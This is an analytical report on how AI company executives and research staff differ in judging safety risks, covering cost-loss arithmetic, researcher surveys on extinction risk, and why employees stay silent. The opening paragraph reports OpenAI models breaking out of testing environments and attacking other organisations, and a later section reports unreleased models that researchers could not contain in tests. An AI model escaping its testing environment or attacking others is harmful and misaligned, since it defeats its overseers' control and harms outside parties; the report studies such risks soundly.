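# How leaders of AI organisations judge safety risks compared with their research staff

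## Who judges the risks of AI, and how their judgements can differ

Two employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations.

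Disagreements like this one matter because a few decisions may create much of the danger from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the risks of harms such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems could stem largely from choices such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A decision-maker is a person who can approve, delay or stop the training or release of an AI system, or its funding. Research staff are the employees who build, test or study the models. Both make risk assessments, which are judgements of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Whether their assessments differ, by how much, and which side is more worried are empirical questions, and public quarrels are poor evidence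 on them.

### What each group sees and controls

Safety researchers look for dangerous behaviour in models, so they are well placed to notice a problem first. Korbak, Wang and Balesni claim that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else" in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. They were in a dispute with OpenAI, which said it dismissed them for a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but their claim fits what researchers work with every day. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's own list of internal resources that its researchers use: saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems. Safety researchers can recommend a delay but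 usually cannot order one.

Other research staff train the models and build the tools, so they work with much of the same material, but they may interpret it differently. For example, an engineer who has seen software faults cause ten alarming logs will be slower to worry about the eleventh, and is sometimes right to be.

Executives mostly see findings in summary, but they also see information that researchers may not, such as contracts, legal advice, the release calendar and competitors' plans. They also control the schedule and the staff. Outsiders can't always tell which executive makes a decision. According to an account carried by DT Next, OpenAI employees told reporters that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved. A poll of OpenAI's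 leadership would therefore have to define whose opinions to count.

A board typically appoints the chief executive and can overrule management, but it depends on what management, or a determined employee, tells it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes staff who took their concerns to the board and top executives. Korbak and his co-signatories addressed their letter to three other OpenAI bodies, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, on the ground that all of them are responsible for overseeing safety.

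Investors control capital and look mainly at accounts, forecasts and whatever the company publishes, including system cards, the reports released with a new model that describe its tests, capabilities and known risks. Philanthropic funders control grants, some of which pay for safety research outside the companies and for outside evaluators. These evaluators are organisations not owned by the developer that test its models or check its claims. Philanthropic funders know what their grantees can find out, which is often less than a junior employee of the developer knows.

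Koessler and her co-authors point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while regulators have intelligence on society's weak points and on the number, means and motives of people who might do harm. Without the other's information, neither can make a very good estimate of the risk of, say, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

### Estimate, information and tolerance

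Two people differ in information when one has facts that the other lacks. They differ in estimate when they have the same facts but give a harm different probabilities or severities. They differ in tolerance when they agree on the risk but disagree about how much of it is acceptable.

Standard risk management separates estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which analysts first gather information and estimate the likelihood and consequences of a harm. The organisation then compares the result with criteria it fixed at the planning stage and decides whether the risk is acceptable. In US aviation, a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies set their own criteria, mostly as capability thresholds,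 which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company adds safeguards or stops a release. These thresholds need not include any figure for likelihood or harm. Koessler and colleagues (2024) found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on either, although companies implicitly accept some level of risk with every release.

A simple rule puts numbers on the missing part. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a model, *p* the probability that the release causes some harm, and *L* the loss if it does, in the same units as *B*. The company should go ahead if

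*B* > *p* × *L*

and so the highest acceptable probability is *B*/*L*. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 100, that is 1%.

Weather forecasters have long used the same arithmetic. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson advise people to take a precaution against bad weather when the probability of that weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 0.1. Holding back a model is also a precaution, with the benefit forgone taking the place of the cost.

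Suppose a researcher and an executive have read the same test results. The researcher puts *p* at 3% and the executive puts it at 0.5%. The researcher calculates an expected loss of 3 against a benefit of 1, and concludes that the company should hold the model back. The executive calculates an expected loss of 0.5 against the same benefit, and concludes that the company should release it. They share the limit of 1% and have both done the sum correctly, so they differ only in their estimates of *p*. A sixfold difference is not strange here. Koessler and her co-authors note that data on past incidents are sparse, that the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood, and that rare and extreme events are generally hard to estimate.

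(The two figures may also answer different questions. For harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, *p* should be the increase that the release causes, and it is unclear whether to count from a world with no such models or from one where a competitor sells something similar. A researcher who uses the first baseline and an executive who uses the second could say 3% and 0.5% without disagreeing about anything in the world.)

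Suppose instead that both start at 0.5%, but only the researcher has seen a certain test log. The behaviour in it is six times as likely from a model that would cause the harm as from one that would not. The odds rise from 0.5 to 99.5 to 3 to 99.5, which gives the researcher a probability of about 2.9%. The two again reach opposite decisions, but this time the executive needs only to read the log and accept what it implies. The executive may also know something the researcher does not. If the executive knows that engineers will add a safeguard before release that cuts the risk to a sixth, a researcher who has not heard of it will still say 3%, which is the risk of releasing the model without the safeguard.

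To illustrate a difference in tolerance, suppose the researcher and the executive have the same facts and agree that the probability of the loss is 2% and its size, *L*, is 100. The researcher values the release at 1, keeps the limit of 1%, and says no. The executive values the model's benefits to customers and science at 4, which gives a limit of 4%, and says yes. More testing will not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree about the danger. The source of the 4% matters, though, because an executive who values the release at 1 but thinks the loss would be only 25 also arrives at that limit, and that is a difference in estimate, about severity. An executive who counts only the quarter of the loss that the company would bear arrives at 4% too.

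Tolerance can also depend on the size of the disaster. Under the plain rule, a loss ten times as large makes the acceptable probability ten times smaller. Koessler and her co-authors cite the Dutch nuclear industry, whose limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. They also report a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British authority accepts a yearly probability of one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss one accepts only one in a hundred billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but a 100,000-fold gap between two competent public bodies suggests that a large difference in tolerance need not mean that one side is reckless.

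### Why a decision against advice settles little

In all the cases above, a researcher says "wait" and an executive releases the model, so an outsider who knows only that outcome cannot tell which difference led to it.

In the dispute over OpenAI's internal security, for example, some staff who raised concerns came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic, which would be a difference in tolerance. They complained, among other things, that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI told reporters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared code store does not contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave. If the staff did not know this, part of the disagreement was about information, but if they knew and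 still thought a theft likely, it was about estimates of the risk. AsiaOne's account is compatible with each of these explanations, though a mixture is probably most likely.

Whether the harm later occurs does not show which estimate was right either, because a harm with a probability of 0.5% sometimes occurs and one with a probability of 3% usually does not.

People can also misreport their risk estimates. Koessler and her colleagues want companies to fix their risk limits in advance because companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight. They concede that a fixed limit creates a new temptation to produce an estimate just under it. If a company's written limit is 1%, an executive who would privately accept 3% has a reason to argue that the risk is 0.5%. On paper, a difference in tolerance then becomes a difference in estimate. A researcher who wants a delay has a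 reason to argue that the risk is 3%.

### What caution costs

A cautious organisation rarely has to refuse release outright. It can instead test for longer, monitor more closely, release in stages (to a few vetted customers first, for instance) or wait until researchers understand a result before continuing. If these measures lower the probability of harm without reducing the benefit of release too much, people who disagree about the risk can still agree on what to do. In the first example, suppose that another month of testing and repairs would reduce the benefit by 0.2 and cut the risk to a sixth of its previous level. The researcher, who would otherwise hold the model back and gain nothing, now expects 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3 from testing first and then releasing. The executive expects about 0.7, compared with 0.5 from releasing at once. Both should choose the month of testing, although they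 still disagree about *p*. If the month reduced the benefit by more than about 0.4, the executive would do better by releasing immediately, and the two would again disagree about what to do.

American courts weigh precautions in a similar way. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, concerned a barge that broke loose and sank while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore. According to the case summary on the study site Casebriefs, liability depends on whether the burden of the precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size.

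The burden of a precaution is easier to observe than its benefit. In August 2026 a senior executive at OpenAI, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's unnamed sources, and any manager there could have listed what those engineers stopped doing. Extra security can also slow the development of new models and complicate a planned sale of shares to the public. The benefit is usually a harm that does not happen, so nobody can observe it. If a company held back 100 releases like the one in the example, and the researcher's 3% estimate was correct each time, it would give up 100 and avoid a loss of about 300. It would be right to hold them back, but about 97 of the releases would have gone well, and nobody would ever learn which ones would have caused harm.

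People pay less attention to warnings after repeated false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004) built this assumption into a model of weather warnings and found that forecasters can then do more good by warning only at a higher probability than the cost-loss rule recommends, especially when users are moderately intolerant of false alarms. Safety researchers are in one way worse off than forecasters, because a company that holds a model back never finds out whether the warning was false, while everyone finds out whether a predicted storm came.

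### What a proper measurement would need

One sound way to measure the gap is to ask the leaders and research staff of one organisation the same questions at the same time. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) used this approach to compare 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Because the survey asked about risk, benefit and value separately, the researchers could also see that the experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. The study did not compare executives with their staff, but the same design would work for that comparison.

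A survey inside a company would have to specify a harm, a period and a baseline, and ask each person for both the probability of that harm and the highest probability they would accept. It should ask twice, before and after everybody had read the same file of test results and planned safeguards. If the probability estimates converged in the second round, that would suggest people had first disagreed because they had different information. Any remaining gap would show that they estimated the risk differently from the same evidence. Answers would need to be anonymous, which is hard when perhaps a dozen people in a company can stop a release. With so few of them, only a large gap could be distinguished from chance.

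The other way is to compare records of decisions with the advice that preceded them. General risk-management standards require organisations to record the results of risk assessments and review them at the appropriate level, and Ziosi and her co-authors note that some rules, including the European Union's, call for developers to give their reasons for a release. Some developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much less is known about how companies decide to use a new model internally, which they often do before any public release. A useful record would include the adviser's estimate, the material the decision-maker had read, the limit that applied and the date of each. It would also have to cover cases where leaders took the advice and cases where staff were content but a leader held back,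 because press reports mostly cover cases where a warning failed and something went wrong.

Outside evaluators might one day compile such records. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November 2026. thezvi quotes terms from the agreement with Apollo Research, which bar Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Published reports could therefore omit advice that a researcher gave only in conversation.

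## What executives, investors and researchers say the risk is

The main surveys of AI researchers leave out the people who run AI companies, so they can't be used to compare a company's leaders with its own staff. The alternative is to compare the answers of researchers, most of whom work at universities, with what a few chief executives have said or written in public. This can show roughly who is more worried, but not how much an executive and a researcher at the same company would disagree.

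### Machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. It did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

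*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) described the previous round, which covered 2,778 researchers in 2023. The 1,321 who answered the same question then gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question.

The median doubled in a year, but the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. In the 2024 survey, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question gave 10% or more. If thirty of that 51% had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

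Most of the 18.2% mean comes from the roughly 26% of respondents who gave a probability of 25% or more. If the half who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 13%, the remaining quarter must have averaged about 52%. An executive who gives a probability of 15% is therefore more worried than the median researcher but much less worried than a sizeable minority of researchers.

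These researchers gave high estimates of the risk but were divided on whether to slow down. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

Few of the respondents are likely to be research staff at the companies that build frontier models. AI Impacts thinks it under-sampled them because those companies publish less and less at the conferences and journals it drew on. The respondents also answered before the security incidents of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a more recent but small poll. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would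 pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

### How far the wording changes the answer

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts also gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation by 2098. The 56-year gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and AI Impacts does not know the reason for it. If describing nearly the same event in two ways can change the answers that much, the same researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction could also change a good deal with the phrasing.

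Open questions give a very different impression of what worries researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed researchers who had recently posted AI preprints, asking them in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. It classed 3.4% of the 3,718 answers as existential risk, 10.6% as malicious use, 9.9% as misuse and 8.8% as misinformation. The existential risk category was arguably too narrow, since the paper counted "alignment and control", "disempowerment", "advanced AI" and general worries about safety separately. Adding all of these brings the share to 12% at most. In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

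The median researcher puts the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10%, yet the profession worries mostly about fraud and fake videos. This is strange, because if the 10% were a settled belief, the size of the loss ought to outweigh nearly every other concern. Part of the explanation may be that AI Impacts set no deadline, so the 10% includes disasters in the distant future. Respondents may also have given a number only because they were asked for one, without otherwise thinking in those terms. A difference between the two samples probably matters less, because AI Impacts found the same ordering among its own respondents. When it asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

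An executive and a campaigner can therefore both be right when the executive says researchers worry mainly about misuse and the campaigner says half of them see at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent loss of power.

Critics blame AI Impacts' question for the difference. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 version. O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how unsure they are. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method's robustness because of various misunderstandings. The critics are right that knowing how to train a network does not make someone good at forecasting the future of civilisation. But the question "what one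 thing most worries you" is also flawed here, because it ranks worries without measuring their size. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 20% and of mass unemployment at 90% might well answer "jobs".

The outcome a survey asks about matters as much as the form of the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, which 272 international experts completed in late 2025. They judged that 18 out of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual. The study counts outcomes far short of extinction as catastrophic, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so its results are less alarming than they first sound next to the AI Impacts median. The financial threshold is the lower of the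 two, because they are equally bad only if a death counts as a loss of $100,000, and most people would put it much higher.

### People who work on safety

Safety researchers are much more worried than other researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, mostly academics, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the survey did not ask for probabilities.

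| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups are very small. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, and the industry averages fit a group of fourteen. Answers to the first statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so an average over fourteen people could easily be off by 0.3, which is the difference between industry and academia. The 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics is hard to explain by chance and more likely reflects selection,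 because most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and people who apply for AI safety fellowships are usually worried already.

Still, the result is a warning against treating research staff as one group. An executive who tells a safety team that it exaggerates may have most of the company's engineers on his side. O’Donovan and colleagues found something similar in their much larger sample: researchers at firms were more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much about AI. (They also found that firm researchers worried more often about hype and jobs and less often about the environment. Existential risk is not among the sectoral differences they report.)

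Older surveys of people who work on long-term AI risk show how much the results depend on who is sampled. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 such people at OpenAI, DeepMind and several non-profit and university groups, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% overall, 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI.

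Another survey from about the same time asked 75 people in overlapping organisations how likely they thought an existential catastrophe due to AI was, including one caused by deliberate misuse. This question covered more scenarios than the first survey's, so anyone who answered both should have given at least as high a number to the second. The median was 10%, lower than in the first survey. Fewer of the respondents worked at MIRI, which explains some of the difference. The answer menu also had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

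More recently, in February 2026, the median among 59 people at a summit on existential risk was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers had invited leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, and one attendee complained that the guest list favoured people who already agreed with each other. An even more striking case of self-selection comes from Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to a public event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. (The organisers had altered the question slightly, and more than two years had passed.)

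### Researchers who have named a number

Several people who work or have worked at the leading AI companies have published personal estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems' goals match human intentions. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no period given, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also mentions a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

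These numbers are less comparable than they look. Hubinger's "more than 10%" resembles the AI Impacts median, but his claim is much stronger, because the machine-learning researchers were also counting permanent disempowerment and their estimates covered all of the future. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Irving's 50% could correspond to almost any yearly rate. Small changes in retelling also matter. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article uses the phrase "this decade", which would shorten the period of Hubinger's forecast from ten years to about four.

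Others have warned without giving a probability. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He did not work on a safety team, so his alarm cannot be attributed to a safety researcher's habits. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Neither warning is easy to convert into a number. "Could", for example, is compatible with a probability of 1% as well as one of 50%.

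It is hard to say how many of their colleagues agree. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of them when the Czech technology site SMARTmania described the series in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he called an absurdly high number. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

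### Leaders of the companies

Chief executives have mostly described the danger in words rather than numbers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly. On 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was right. Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment work, quoted Amodei's essay when he wrote that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". At least in public, he and Amodei took similar positions.

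Irving thought Amodei had not gone far enough. According to SMARTmania, he believes the companies exaggerate how much the problem depends on coordination, and that any of them could simply stop on its own. Amodei and Irving may well agree that the present pace is dangerous but disagree about whether one company would reduce the danger by stopping while its competitors continued.

Altman later praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, calling it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The chief scientist is a leader who comes from research, so not every executive learns about the risks second-hand.

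Executives have reasons to exaggerate the risk. Their companies benefit if customers and investors believe a product is powerful enough to endanger civilisation, and a chief executive who helps to define the problem may also help to write the rules. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". But a company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic now does, also has reasons to keep quiet about a disaster its products might cause, because frightening statements can attract regulators and lawyers can quote them later.

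Coxon thinks understatement is more common. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible", but that he has heard the same people express fear. If he is right, public statements make leaders look calmer than they are, and some of the apparent gap between leaders and staff is a difference between what people say in public and in private. But his post is one former employee's account of other people's conversations, and an anonymous survey would be a much better test.

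Safety researchers have interests too. High estimates of the risk bring money and attention to their field, and someone who has resigned over a danger would find it awkward to decide soon afterwards that it was small. This doesn't show that anyone is insincere, but it does mean readers should discount both sides' public statements a little, though nobody knows by how much.

Investors' views are even harder to determine, because none of these surveys included them. The share prices of AI companies do not show how likely investors think extinction is, either. An investor who believed in a 10% chance of extinction would have little reason to sell those shares and buy others, since no shares would be worth anything afterwards. A high valuation is therefore compatible with any view of the largest risk. It would be better evidence of how investors judge smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack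 that leads to ruinous lawsuits against one company, because an investor can avoid that loss by owning something else.

### Employees who think executives are out of touch

In November 2026, multiple employees of frontier AI companies said that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that researchers found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and said many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. Some insiders thought the technical problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

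This is the best available evidence that leaders are less worried than some of their own staff, but it has limits. "Multiple" employees could mean three or twenty, and employees who are content with their executives have less reason to call a reporter. The employees were also estimating what their executives believe, and they could be wrong.

The complaint does not show whether executives missed the test results or saw them and considered them less serious. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which would be a difference in how much risk they tolerate.

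The companies responded mostly by describing their precautions. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in training a recent model while it improved security. If these measures are real and costly, they are evidence against the idea that executives ignore the danger. Executives may still judge the risk to be lower than researchers do, since an executive who estimates it at 5% may take many precautions and still seem complacent to a researcher who estimates it at 50%.

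### Who is more worried than whom

Because leaders rarely give probabilities that match a survey question, it is easier to compare the groups by the pace they want. At the end of 2024 about a third of machine-learning researchers favoured slower development. Amodei joined that third, at least in public, when he called for a slowdown in September 2026, and so did Altman when he agreed with him. Measured against the typical machine-learning researcher, both were on the cautious side. Measured against Irving, or against the employees who want training to stop, they were not. (The comparison is rough, because many researchers may have changed their minds after the events of 2026.)

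Anyone who claims that leaders underrate the risk needs to specify which leaders and which researchers they mean. Amodei and Altman are a poor guide to leaders in general, because they run only two companies and both have talked about the dangers of AI for years.

Heads of AI companies might be more worried than the average researcher partly because they expect AI to improve faster. Portfolio reports that the median forecaster on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories. People who expect human-level AI soon, or at all, tend to see more danger in it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. At the summit in February 2026, people who expected human-level AI later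 gave somewhat lower risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25), and the expected dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Expecting fast progress may therefore explain some of a chief executive's concern, but probably not most of it.

### Whose estimate to trust

No one group's view settles how large the risk is. Safety researchers have studied the danger most closely, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Executives have access to more information than most outsiders, but they also have the most money at stake. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a financial or political interest. They add that sociologists expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than those one step away. By that reasoning, we should be suspicious of both a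 researcher who is very sure the risk is 70% and an executive who is very sure it is 1%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of forecasting ordinary events such as elections. Their estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction between 2023 and 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

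Averaging does not help much with a range like that, because the result depends heavily on the method. The ordinary average of those two figures is about 18%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.06%, roughly 300 times smaller. Forecasters use both methods. A company that wanted to base a release decision on "what the experts think" would have to choose a method first, and could pick one that gave it the answer it wanted.

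A good record on elections is some reason to listen to a forecaster, though perhaps not a strong one for an event with no precedent. Waiting will not settle much either, partly because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Suppose that ten years pass and humanity survives. Someone who had put extinction at 10% would have given survival a 90% probability, and a sceptic who had said 1% would have given it 99%. The evidence would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1, which should hardly change anybody's mind. Survival would be stronger evidence against Williams's forecast. If three years pass without regulation or a slowdown and humanity survives, the result will favour the sceptic by a factor of 3.3.

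## Why staff stay silent or soften a warning

Employees who call their executives out of touch may be right about what the executives believe but wrong about why, because an executive can't weigh a concern that nobody passed on. A researcher has to notice a problem, decide to mention it and choose the words, and then each manager has to decide whether to repeat it. The concern can be lost or softened at any of these steps, even if nobody lies.

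### How a concern gets lost on the way up

What people notice depends partly on what they expect. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's system cards until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay that Mint quotes, he described a safety approach that "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". Someone who shares that optimism may treat an odd test result as a fault to fix by Thursday, when a more anxious colleague would treat it as a reason to delay the release. The optimist will often be right, since many faults are fixable, but will also see nothing to report. (OpenAI replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.)

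People who are worried still hesitate to say so. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment in which students learned that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news. The students were more willing to give him the whole message when the news was good. When it was bad, they tended to leave out what kind of news it was. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". The students had not caused the bad news and the other participant had no power over them, so people seem to dislike delivering bad news even when they risk nothing by doing so. Reporting problems is part of a safety researcher's job, which should make it easier, but the person who hears the report may also decide the researcher's pay.

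Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence is often caused by the organisation rather than by the timidity of individuals. Their article set out a theory and reported no new data. In their account, some managers dislike criticism and believe that they know best and that employees are mostly self-interested. These managers keep decisions at the top and give staff few ways to object. Employees talk to one another and come to share the belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. If the theory is right, hiring bolder researchers would not help much, because they would come to believe the same thing.

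A researcher can also report a concern but word it so mildly that it loses most of its force. For example, "we should delay the release" might become "we may want to keep an eye on this". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He also thought that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what it considered fit to publish. This is one former employee's account of publications rather than internal memos, but people who learn to write carefully for one audience may well do the same for another. Some softening is also honest, since researchers who aren't sure what a result means should say so.

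Then managers have to pass the concern on. Suppose there are four levels between the researcher and the chief executive, and each passes on a concern with probability 0.8. The concern reaches the top with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or 41% of the time. Every manager in this company repeats most of what they hear, and most concerns still fail to arrive. If each level passed on 90%, the figure would be 66%. Removing two of the levels, and leaving the managers as they were, would give 64%.

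The calculation assumes that managers decide independently, which is doubtful. Suppose instead that half of all concerns are easy to repeat and always get passed on, while the other half are awkward and each level passes them on only 60% of the time. The average at each level is still 80%. Now 56% of concerns reach the top, which looks better, but only 13% of the awkward ones do, and a worry about the date of a major release is probably awkward.

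A softened warning can do as much damage as one that never arrives. The researcher in the earlier example estimated a 3% risk from a release, and the company's limit was 1%. If each of four managers lowers the figure they receive by a quarter, perhaps because no harm followed the last warning, the executive sees about 0.95% and approves the release.

Managers should still hold some concerns back, because a chief executive can read ten reports carefully but not a hundred. Suppose researchers raise 100 concerns, of which 10 are serious, and each of four levels of management passes on 80% of the serious ones and 50% of the others. About four serious concerns and six others would reach the chief executive, but about six serious ones would not.

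Because staff may not pass on their concerns, an executive should not assume that silence means there is no problem. If researchers have spotted a serious problem in one release out of five, and the executive hears about it 41% of the time, an executive who hears nothing should still put the chance of such a problem at about 13%.

### What AI employees say about speaking up

The most striking figure comes from a poor source, a poll published in October 2026 by the public relations firm Movchan Agency. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

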